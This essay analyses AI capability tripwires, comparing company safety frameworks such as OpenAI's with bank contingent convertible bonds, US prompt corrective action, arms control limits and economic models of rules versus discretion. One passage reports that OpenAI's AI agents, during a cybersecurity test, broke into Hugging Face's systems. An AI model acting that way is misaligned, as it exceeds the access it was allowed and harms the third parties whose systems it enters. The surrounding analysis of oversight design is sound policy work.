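# Automatic capability triggers for AI: designs that resist renegotiation and manipulation

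## What a capability tripwire is made of

A capability tripwire is a rule, agreed in adv, that specifies what will happen if an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. AI companies write such rules into their published safety policies, and some commercial contracts contain them too. The parties agree on the response early so that nobody has to choose it when a product is finished and competitors are close behind. But as a system nears the stated level, the parties bound by the rule have reasons to blur the measurement, delay the finding or rewrite the rule. Banks, bank supervisors and arms control negotiators have worked with such rules for decades, and their experience is the best available guide to how AI tripwires will work in practice.

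### One trigger, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a good example of a tripwire. It sets two levels of concern, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. The framework pairs this description with an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

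Every tripwire has five parts. The *measure* is the quantity the rule tracks. In this tripwire, it is the model's performance on the automated tests that every covered model takes before release, and on slower tests called "deep dives" in which, for example, outside experts probe the model.

The *threshold* is the value of the measure that triggers the consequence. OpenAI describes its threshold in words. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the described threshold, but the company decides by weighing all its evidence. This leaves a lot of room for judgment in relating a test score to a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

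In the *declaration*, someone or a formula establishes that the measure has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads the results and judges whether this has happened. Its recommendations go to the company's top leadership, which can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders may test the model but have no vote.

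The *consequence* is what must happen once the tripwire is triggered. Under OpenAI's rule, the halt lasts until OpenAI has written the standard that ends it, so the company controls how its own halt ends.

The last part is the *amendment rule*, which sets the terms on which someone can waive, change or delete the trigger. OpenAI revises its framework on its own authority. It may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

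Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved all five parts. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security controls. Eleven days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Development had slowed but not fully stopped. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its own AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter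 controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. Whether this counts as halting development depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical standard, and OpenAI was the only judge of that.

### False alarms and missed crossings

A trigger can fire when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is present (a missed crossing), and AI tests are prone to both errors. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of AI tripwires in 2023, explained why in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it once someone words the request differently, trains the model a little further or gives it better tools. Testers therefore have to try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A false alarm can occur when a model passes a test because it has memorised similar problems,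 but fails at new ones.

OpenAI ran into the memorisation problem with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have included material from the test, the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on this version. On elicitation, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

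Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Karnofsky recommended a buffer, so that the consequence follows when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived. This leads to fewer missed crossings but more false alarms. That tradeoff is sensible where a miss could be catastrophic, but every false alarm takes the developer's time and money, and in a company framework the developer also makes the declaration.

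### Bonds that turn into shares

The purest automatic triggers are in bank finance. A bank funds its lending partly with debt (deposits and bonds that it must repay in full) and partly with equity, the shareholders' money, which has no repayment date and takes the first losses. A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, starts as debt. When its trigger is met, it turns into shares or the bank writes it off. Either way, the bank owes less and its equity rises, without having to find new investors during a crisis. The main class of CoCo is the AT1 bond, which regulators count as "Additional Tier 1" capital.

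The measure is the CET1 ratio:

CET1 ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

In the definition that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, the ratio's numerator consists mainly of common shares, retained earnings and disclosed reserves, after regulatory adjustments. The denominator weights each asset by its risk, so a safe government bond may add nothing while an ordinary company loan may count in full. Under the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, the ratio must be at least 4.5% at all times, and the BIS text adds a buffer of 2.5% on top. The lowest trigger that the Basel rules accept for an AT1 bond is 5.125%, a quarter of the way up that buffer, but a bank may choose a higher one.

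Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €7 billion of common equity, a ratio of 7%. If it loses €2 billion, the ratio drops to 5%, which meets the trigger. If the risk-weighted assets stay the same, the bank needs €125 million of new equity to return to 5.125%. The bonds must supply at least that much, or their full amount if they total less.

The contract fixes the consequence as tightly as the threshold. Under *Additional Tier 1 capital* (2019), a chapter of UK bank law, a bond that converts must state either a conversion rate, with a limit on the amount, or a range within which it will convert. A write-down must reduce what the holder could claim if the bank became insolvent, so it cannot be only an accounting entry.

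But AT1 investors can also lose money outside the formula, because regulators can impose losses when they judge that a bank is failing. GlobalCapital's *When is a trigger not a trigger?* rated that risk much greater than the risk of a bank breaching 5.125%. A bond with an automatic trigger may therefore also have one that depends on an official's decision.

### A ladder for American banks

Bank supervision used the word "tripwire" long before anyone applied it to AI. In March 1991 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed how supervisors had dealt with troubled banks and found that in 37 of 72 cases they could and should have acted more strongly. *Bank Supervision* (1991) proposed a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices. Congress legislated later that year. The resulting rules, known as prompt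 corrective action (PCA), still required supervisors to act, but based that requirement mainly on a bank's capital. GAO later blamed this choice of measure for late responses.

PCA sorts banks into five categories. The ratios below are those for national banks in July 2026, taken from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The total capital, Tier 1 and CET1 ratios use progressively stricter definitions of capital and divide it by risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets, with no risk weights.

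| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | CET1 | Leverage | Required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | Capital restoration plan; limits on growth and expansion |
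| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulator must impose at least one measure from a statutory list |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank has to pass every test to stay in the top two categories. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

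The statute, published on the US government's govinfo site, gives an undercapitalised bank about 45 days to submit its restoration plan and the regulator about 60 days to answer. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not let its assets grow from one quarter to the next, buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. If the bank is one category lower, the regulator must act but can choose how. Its options include making the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, pay less interest on deposits or dismiss its directors. In the lowest category, the regulator has less choice and generally must close the bank within 90 days, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

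The declaration also leaves some room for discretion. A regulator that finds unsafe practices can treat a bank as if it were one category lower, but it cannot move the bank into the critical category this way, so only the bank's capital ratio can start the 90-day clock. The amendment rule has limits too. Regulators set the ratios by regulation, but Congress barred them from setting the critical level below 2%, and a regulator that wants to drop one of the basic measures needs the agreement of the other banking agencies.

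### Limits and sanctions in arms control

Arms control, unlike the banking cases, shows how a limit differs from a tripwire. Many treaties limit a quantity, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did when it capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. Such a limit has a measure, a threshold and usually inspectors to check it, but by itself it has no consequence. If a state exceeds the limit, it has broken a promise, and the other parties must decide how to respond.

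A sanctions trigger sets the response in advance and often ties it to an event. US law, for example, directs the president to impose sanctions on a country outside the recognised nuclear powers that detonates a nuclear device. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 went further for Iran. Under its "snapback" procedure, sanctions returned unless the Council voted otherwise. Likewise, an AI company that publishes a dangerous capability level without committing to a specific response when a model reaches it has set a limit rather than a tripwire.

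### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper gave the AI version its general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. He called these rules if-then commitments, and capability X the tripwire. His example was a model that could coach a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect such a model soon get safeguards soon, while people who think it will never exist have agreed to little more than some testing.

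Where should the tripwires go? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, offered five criteria:

- The capability belongs to a plausible account of how the harm would come about.
- Containing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix will do, the developer can simply apply it, with no need for an elaborate commitment.
- Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high. His guide was a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
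- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The fourth criterion is the most useful for drafting. Most tests at the time were much easier than the feared task, so a model's failure was reassuring but a pass proved little. A limit eval might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as hard as making a biological weapon. If the model passes, no practical test remains that could show the danger is absent, and Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it is present. His six candidate tripwires covered help for amateurs with chemical or biological weapons, help for state weapons programmes, mass persuasion, state cyber operations, the discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI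 research. He deliberately left out enforcement, transparency and accountability, so his criteria help with the measure and the threshold but hardly with the declaration or the amendment rule.

Companies were already writing rules of this type. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly since. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such rules, known as safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve allowed the company to revise them.

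The table compares these families on the five parts, using OpenAI's framework to represent the AI group. The families differ most in who makes the declaration and who can change the rule.

| Family | Measure | Threshold | Declaration | Consequence | Amendment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 bonds | CET1 ratio | 5.125%, or higher if the contract says so | The bank calculates the ratio; regulators can also step in | Conversion into shares, or write-down | Contract terms; a change normally needs bondholders' consent |
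| Prompt corrective action | Capital ratios | A set of ratios for each category | The regulator, relying heavily on the bank's own reports | Restoration plan, then imposed measures, then closure | Regulators, above a floor that Congress set |
| Arms control limits | Weapons, material or enrichment level | A number in the agreement | Inspectors report; the parties judge | None in the limit itself | The parties, by agreement |
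| Sanctions triggers | An event, such as a nuclear test | Whether the event happened | A government or the Security Council | Sanctions | The legislature or Council that made the rule |
| AI safety frameworks | Test results and expert assessment | A description of ability in words | The company | Stronger safeguards; at Critical, a halt until standards exist | The company |

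## Automatic rules and discretion compared

OpenAI decides both whether a model has crossed its Critical threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough to continue, so its tripwire is largely discretionary. The argument for discretion is that a competent decision-maker can do whatever a good rule would require, and can also depart from the rule when it is wrong. The economist Fischer noted in a review of the same debate in monetary policy that this argument seemed to give discretion the advantage until 1977.

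### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government with discretion can end up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even if it makes the best available choice at every step. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. If it announced that it would never build dams or levees there, and people believed this, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice left. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees.

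This problem is called time inconsistency. Making a promise is the best choice at first, but when the promise falls due, whoever made it would do better to break it, and everyone foresees this.

The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do in response, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all four. People choose x₁ with the later policy in mind, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would choose the value at which

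∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given, so it sets only the first two terms to zero. It leaves out the remaining term, the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, which in the flood plain example is the houses people would not have built. The two choices agree only if that term is zero.

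Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the problem with discretion arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

A promise to halt AI development at a stated capability has the same structure. It is valuable partly because staff, investors and customers prepare for the halt, by building safeguards early and not counting on revenue from a model that the company may hold back. If they expect the company to go ahead anyway, they will not prepare, and halting will be more expensive when a model reaches that capability.

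Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay works as an amendment rule, because a policymaker who wants to escape today's obligation gains nothing from a change that takes effect in two years.

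### Why a regulator might leave a bad bank open

Bank closure is the closest well-studied case to a tripwire. Economists call it forbearance when a regulator has grounds to act but chooses not to. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models this choice as a game between a bank and a regulator.

*Economics of Banking* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, gives a two-round version. In each round the bank invests deposits of 1 in either a safe project, which returns 1 + r, or a risky one, which returns 1 + ρ with probability p and otherwise nothing. The risky project pays more if it succeeds but less on average. After the bank's first choice, the regulator sees which project it picked and decides whether to close the bank. Closing it costs the regulator C, while leaving it open costs C only if the bank fails. The regulator covers the depositors' losses in either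 case.

Suppose r is 10%, ρ is 50%, p is 0.7 and C is 0.5. The bank expects to earn 0.49 if it gambles in both rounds, 0.42 if it gambles in one and 0.20 if it never gambles. Once it has gambled in the first round, closing it would cost the regulator 0.80 on average, compared with 0.645 for leaving it open and letting it gamble again. The regulator therefore leaves it open, and the bank gambles twice because it expects this.

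If the regulator could bind itself to close any bank that gambles in the first round, a first-round gamble would earn the bank only 0.35. The bank would therefore play safe in the first round and gamble only in the second. The regulator's expected cost would fall from 0.645 to 0.42, and the regulator would never have to carry out the threat.

A lower closure cost, C, can reverse the result. With these numbers, the regulator closes a gambling bank without any binding rule if C is below (1 − p)(1 − 2pρ)/p², or about 0.18. But if C is between 0.18 and 0.39, the regulator perversely closes a bank that has played safe, because it expects that bank to gamble next, and spares a bank that has already gambled. If p were below 0.6, the bank would want to gamble only once, and the regulator would leave it open however low the closure cost was.

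Reputation can also give a regulator a reason to keep its word. Kasa and Spiegel (2008), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, noted that a regulator who will face the same situation repeatedly would lose credibility later by breaking its word. Reputation helps less when many banks are in trouble together. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, found that rescuing some or all of them then becomes the regulator's best choice, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. AI developers that reached a dangerous threshold within weeks of each other might be hard to halt for a similar reason.

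The threat of closure also deters a bank only if the bank has something to lose. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking* (Suarez, 1994) models a bank that is deterred only by the future profits it would lose if closed. Under perfect competition those profits are zero, so the closure rule has no effect on how much risk the bank takes. By the same reasoning, a halt is a weak threat to an AI company that expects to fail without its next release.

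### When forbearance is the right policy

In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005) asked what taxpayers and depositors would agree to before anything went wrong. In their model, entrepreneurs fund long-term projects with bank loans backed by collateral, such as a house. The collateral can lose its value for reasons unrelated to the project. An entrepreneur can then keep the project and abandon the collateral, so the bank cannot recover the loan even though the project is sound. Depositors can also withdraw their money and leave. Taxpayers, who cannot leave, agree to insure depositors only if the premiums they collect in good times cover, on average, what they pay out in bad times.

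The best policy depends on how likely the collapse seemed beforehand. If it was unlikely, taxpayers collect premiums often enough to pay for full insurance, and the regulator should let sound projects continue. If it was likely, the premiums are too small to cover the losses, and the regulator has to liquidate some projects to make up the difference.

Take a project that grows 10% in each of two periods, with collateral that has the same chance of becoming worthless in each. Assume that the regulator can recover whatever was invested by liquidating, losing only the future growth. Their formulas then give three ranges:

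- If the chance of collapse is below about 9% per period, the regulator should never liquidate.
- From 9% to about 15%, it should liquidate only after a collapse in the last period, when there is no growth left to lose.
- Above 15%, it should liquidate as soon as the collateral collapses.

The model leaves out moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. Kocherlakota and Shim contrasted their result with an earlier model of Shim's, in which the banker's effort is hidden from the regulator. Under the best plan in that model, the regulator always acts promptly, although it may choose at random between closing a bank and bailing it out.

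Both considerations favour prompt action on AI tripwires. Developers write thresholds for abilities they think could arrive fairly soon, so a crossing should rarely be a great surprise. They also control how fast they approach a threshold and how well they prepare for it, and they would handle both worse if they expected leniency.

### How much choice to remove

A rule can leave some choice. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but knows they will later be tempted to spend too much. Beforehand, the person values spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the benefit of each and θ is how much the person needs to spend. The later self, who alone observes θ, values the same pair at θU(c) + βW(k), where a smaller β means a stronger temptation.

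The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Some requests to spend are so large that no possible need could justify them from the earlier self's point of view. Allowing a range of choices there has no benefit, so the rule should treat all such cases alike. In fact the limit should start to bind a little before that point. When the cutoff θₚ lies inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies

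θₚ/β = the average of θ over all cases where θ ≥ θₚ

If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a β of 0.9 puts the cutoff at about 1.23, and the minimum binds in 27% of cases. It binds in half of cases when β is 0.8 and in all of them when β is 0.5 or lower, leaving no discretion.

This result depends on several assumptions. If the person faces no temptation, full freedom is best. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could state how much to spend at each level of need, and the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear. If needs have no upper limit and extreme ones are common enough, full freedom can again be best. A simple minimum alone is best only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) rises all the way to the cutoff, where F is the cumulative distribution of needs and f is its density. Otherwise, a more complicated menu of permitted choices does better.

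Amador and colleagues also applied their results to governments that want to spend more than their citizens would like, and to people whose consumption affects others. An AI developer resembles both because it knows more about its model than outsiders do and bears only part of the harm the model could cause. That suggests letting the developer make most choices itself, with a hard limit that rules out those almost no honest reading of the evidence could justify. Better outside testing weakens the case for discretion, since the developer's private knowledge is the reason for allowing it any.

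### A worked comparison

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having crossed a dangerous threshold. If it has and nobody acts, the harm is 100. Acting prevents the harm, but the developer loses 30. The available test misses 10% of crossings and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that have not crossed. The developer bears 20 of the harm, and outsiders bear the other 80.

| Arrangement | When someone acts | Expected loss to everyone |
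|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | Never | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Automatic rule | After every positive test | (0.18 × 30) + (0.02 × 100) + (0.08 × 30) = 9.8 |
| Ideal discretion with full information | After every real crossing, and at no other time | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |

Even when the developer is certain that the model has crossed the threshold, acting adds 30 to its loss and prevents only 20, so it never acts. The loss under the rule comes from justified action (5.4), missed crossings (2) and false alarms (2.4).

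In this example, a rule based on even a poor test does better than a biased developer's judgment. For a false-alarm rate of x, the rule's expected loss is 7.4 + 24x, which reaches the developer's expected loss of 20 when x is 52.5%. If false alarms stay at 10% and the miss rate rises instead, the rule does better until the test misses about 83% of crossings.

The rule is more vulnerable when crossings are rare. If the error rates stay at 10% but the chance of a crossing drops below about 4.5%, ignoring every alarm does less harm on average than obeying every alarm, because at least 70% of the alarms are false. This agrees in direction with Kocherlakota and Shim's result, though for a different reason.

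An unbiased decision-maker who saw only the test result would do what the rule requires. After a positive test, the chance of a real crossing is 69%, so the expected harm of 69 exceeds the loss from acting. After a negative test, the chance is under 3%. The gap of 3.8 between the rule and ideal discretion therefore comes entirely from information that the test does not capture, and a decision-maker would need that information as well as good intentions to close it.

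The result also depends on the developer bearing little of the harm. If it bore more than 30 and knew for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold, it would act every time the model had, and do better than the rule. If it had only the test result, it would act on a positive one only if it bore more than 43.

### Breach and renegotiation

A rule can also fail through renegotiation, when the parties agree to drop it. Neither then has any reason to complain, whereas a party hurt by a breach of an ordinary contract can object, sue or demand compensation.

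Suppose the developer in the example has a contract with a commercial partner that requires it to act after a crossing, and that the two together bear the cost of 30 and the harm of 20. If the model really has crossed, waiving the rule leaves them better off by 10 and outsiders worse off by 80. A penalty for breach does not prevent this if the developer owes it to the partner, since the partner can forgive it in return for a share of the 10. The right to enforce the rule has to belong to someone who bears the harm, or to someone the parties cannot pay to give it up.

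Taxpayers are outsiders when a bank and its regulator agree on leniency. Kocherlakota and Shim's model protects them by requiring their consent at the outset, but in practice the bank and regulator can negotiate a waiver later without it. An AI company's own safety framework protects outsiders even less, because the company can change it without anyone else's agreement.

Waiving the consequence of a false alarm saves 30 and harms nobody. But the parties have the same reason to call an alarm false whether or not it is, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was false.

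### The case for discretion

The worked example assumes that the people who wrote the rule foresaw the danger and chose the right response, but they may not have. Halac and Yared, who extended Amador and colleagues' approach to shocks that persist over time, noted that fiscal rules cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be optimal. Even Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies. An AI rule that failed to anticipate a situation might require a company to withhold a model just when defenders need it to repair software that attackers are already exploiting.

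A rule can also rest on a bad measure. In Kasa and Spiegel's model, a bank's financial position is the sum of its own effort, its luck and a shock that hits every bank, and the regulator sees only the total. A fixed threshold therefore punishes careful banks in a bad year. Kasa and Spiegel found that the regulator could get the same effort at lower expected cost to taxpayers by closing banks that fell far enough below the industry average, a rule that is more lenient in bad times than in good ones.

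This is an argument for a better rule more than for discretion, since the regulator announces the standard in advance. The regulator would still be tempted to break that standard by closing banks that were merely unlucky, to stop them from taking large risks to recover. The idea also transfers poorly to AI. The industry average helps a bank regulator because it reveals shocks common to all banks, but a rival's release of a dangerous model does not make a developer's own model safer. At most, it reduces the extra harm that another such model would do.

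The example also sets the loss from a false alarm at 30, the same as for a justified response. If a mistaken halt did more than about 158 in damage, for example by interrupting services that hospitals relied on, the rule would do worse than the developer who never acts.

People may also react to the trigger before it fires. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, modelled a regulator that announces how many withdrawals it will tolerate before it takes over a bank. Early intervention leaves more assets for the remaining depositors but destroys some value, because the regulator has to sell assets cheaply or manages them less well than the bank did. Depositors who fear the takeover rush to withdraw first. As the regulator becomes more tolerant, a run becomes less likely at first, then more likely. A very strict policy can leave the bank less stable than a promise never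 to intervene, even though the regulator in this model always keeps its word.

Ennis and Keister (2007) reached a more favourable view of commitment. In their model, a believable promise to suspend all payments once a run begins would prevent runs altogether. An authority that cannot commit will suspend payments only partly, and runs can then occur. The two views differ largely because they assume different losses from intervention. Schilling noted that full deterrence works in the classic model of bank runs because the assets are safe and the regulator manages them as well as the bank does. Where intervention destroys value, the remedy is for the regulator to commit to a less sensitive threshold.

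The two ways of departing from a rule also carry different risks. In the worked example, a fully informed and unbiased official who could act when the test raised no alarm would reduce the expected loss from 9.8 to 8.4, and one who could waive false alarms would reduce it to 7.4. The biased developer would never use the first power, so giving it that power does no harm. But it would use the second to waive every alarm, and the loss would go back to 20. As long as the bias is towards inaction, a developer can safely have discretion to do more than the rule requires, but someone else should hold the power to waive the rule.

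## Choosing the measure: lessons from bank capital rules

The automatic rule in the worked example did well because its test caught nine in ten crossings in time to prevent harm. Prompt corrective action (PCA) relies on a slower measure, a bank's capital. When hundreds of American banks failed after 2007, regulators generally took the steps that PCA required. Yet the banks that passed through PCA's lower categories before failing cost the deposit insurance fund, which protects customers of failed banks, about as much per dollar of assets as the failed banks that did not.

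### Supervision before PCA

GAO's 1991 review examined 72 cases, a random sample of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards in January 1988, and criticised supervisors in 37. In 26 of those 37 cases, the practices that had depleted the bank's capital remained uncorrected. In 35 of them, the bank had not fully complied with earlier orders, had repeatedly broken banking rules or faced questions about insider dealing.

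Firm action by regulators seemed to help banks recover. Of the 72 banks, 22 rebuilt their capital and fixed the cause of the problem, and regulators had used their strongest available measures against 15 of them. Another 20 banks did neither, and regulators had not used their strongest measures against 14 of those. The relationship was statistically significant, but regulators chose which banks to be firm with, so some of the relationship may reflect differences between the banks.

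The regulators held back partly because they preferred to cooperate with managers and feared that a formal order would scare off investors. They also tended to wait until capital fell below the minimum. At least a year before that, examiners had already recorded serious problems with assets at 61% of the banks and with earnings at 71%.

GAO therefore proposed four stages of intervention, two of which would start before a bank's problems had affected its capital. Congress made only the capital stages firmly mandatory, so the mandatory consequences depended on the measure that was slowest to reflect a bank's problems. A companion provision, section 39, required regulators to set standards for management, asset quality and earnings. The standards for asset quality and earnings were originally to be numerical, but in 1994 Congress gave regulators wide flexibility over how and when to use section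 39. They have seldom used it. In 2024, Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had not used it to escalate concerns about a bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises some banks and runs the insurance fund, had done so three times since January 2018.

### PCA in a crisis

PCA looked successful at first. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) examined 18 banks that went through it between 2001 and 2005, and 15 survived, merged or closed without costing the insurance fund anything. But the sample was small and hand-picked, and it came from a period of strong growth. The number of undercapitalised banks had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005.

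The crisis gave a harsher result. GAO's 2011 study covered January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest PCA categories. By the end of the period:

- 270 had failed.
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.
- 46 had dissolved, many of them through mergers, with little or no loss to the fund.
- 30 were open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list.

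Another 25 banks failed without first entering any of the three categories. These figures leave out 13 institutions that received special assistance, such as rescues meant to protect the financial system.

All 270 banks that failed after going through PCA caused losses to the fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without it. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for PCA banks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

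This comparison shows that once a bank was heading for failure, passing through PCA first saved the fund little or nothing. It does not measure the total effect of PCA. Every insured bank was subject to the rule, including the 25, so there was no group of banks without it. A bank that raised capital early to avoid the lower categories would also not appear among the failures.

One reason is that regulators had little time. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and settling a restoration plan alone could take more than three months. And 108 of the 270 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they entered PCA, skipping the first of its three categories.

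The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the period was exceptional and that troubled banks could not raise capital. GAO replied that a banking crisis is when PCA matters most. That is a fair answer for a rule meant to limit losses from failures, but the objection suggests that PCA might work better when only a few banks are in trouble.

### Why capital falls late

A bad loan reduces a bank's capital only after several steps:

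1. The bank lends carelessly. New loans bring in interest and fees, so its profits may rise at first.
2. Some borrowers stop paying. These loans are now "nonperforming", but the bank may still carry them at close to their full value.
3. The bank adds to its allowance, a reserve for probable loan losses. Each addition is an expense that reduces its profit.
4. When these expenses exceed the rest of its profit, the bank makes a loss, which comes out of its equity. Only then does its capital ratio drop sharply.

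The third step gives the bank a lot of control over the timing. Suppose it has $100 million of loans, $8 million of equity and a profit of $1 million a year before loan losses. Borrowers stop paying on $15 million of loans, and the bank will eventually lose $6 million of that. If it recognises the whole loss now, its equity falls to $3 million and its assets to $95 million. Its ratio is then 3.2%, which makes it undercapitalised. If it adds only $1 million to its allowance this year, that expense offsets its profit and it still reports a ratio of 8%.

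*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, attributes the gap between banks' reported capital and their true condition to delayed write-downs of this kind and rapidly falling asset values. A bank can delay a write-down to hide losses or because it honestly expects its borrowers to recover, and its reported capital ratio is the same either way.

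GAO's data show how long the lag was. The table compares banks that eventually failed with healthy banks in the same states.

| Quarter | Nonperforming loans, failed banks (% of assets) | Nonperforming loans, healthy banks (% of assets) | Leverage ratio, failed banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2006 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 11.21% |
| Fourth quarter 2007 | 3.18 | 1.00 | 9.49% |
| Second quarter 2008 | 5.73 | 1.48 | 8.45% |
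| Fourth quarter 2008 | 8.66 | 2.19 | 6.35% |
| Second quarter 2009 | 11.28 | 2.98 | 4.33% |

By the end of 2007, nonperforming loans at the failing banks had more than quadrupled, but the banks as a group still had a leverage ratio nearly twice the 5% required of a well-capitalised bank. Even in mid-2009 the ratio was above 4%, the level below which a bank is undercapitalised.

### Measures that moved earlier

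GAO also built a statistical model to find out which measures would have given more warning. GAO started with five ratios that researchers had used to predict failures in earlier crises. Three of them measured equity, earnings and nonperforming loans as shares of assets. The other two measured easily sold securities and large certificates of deposit as shares of liabilities. The certificates represented funding that a bank could lose quickly. GAO added an index of how concentrated a bank's lending was in a few sectors.

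All six helped predict failure. For an average bank in the model, the chance of failing within a year was about 2.8%. A one-standard-deviation rise in nonperforming loans raised this to 7.8%, and a similar rise in concentration raised it to 3.7%. Capital was also a strong predictor at this range, since a one-standard-deviation increase cut the chance of failure to about 0.1%.

The difference between the measures appears at longer range. GAO published the model's coefficients for one-year and two-year horizons. They imply the following changes in the odds of failure, meaning the chance that a bank fails divided by the chance that it survives:

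| One percentage point more of | One-year horizon | Two-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Equity ÷ assets | −31% | −8% |
| Earnings ÷ assets | −37% | −49% |
| Nonperforming loans ÷ assets | +32% | +53% |

For predictions two years ahead, capital loses most of its predictive value, while earnings and bad loans become more informative. But the model fits much worse at two years than at one (0.22 against 0.47 on a standard measure of fit). Earlier warnings are therefore less certain, and a trigger that gives regulators more time will cause more false alarms.

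GAO estimated that in early 2008 the banks that later failed without their capital levels triggering PCA had an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Even if that 20% was accurate, four in five banks with that score would have survived the year. GAO also tested the model on the same data it had used to fit it, so the model might do worse in another crisis. However, GAO took the five ratios from research in the 1990s, so it did not choose them with hindsight.

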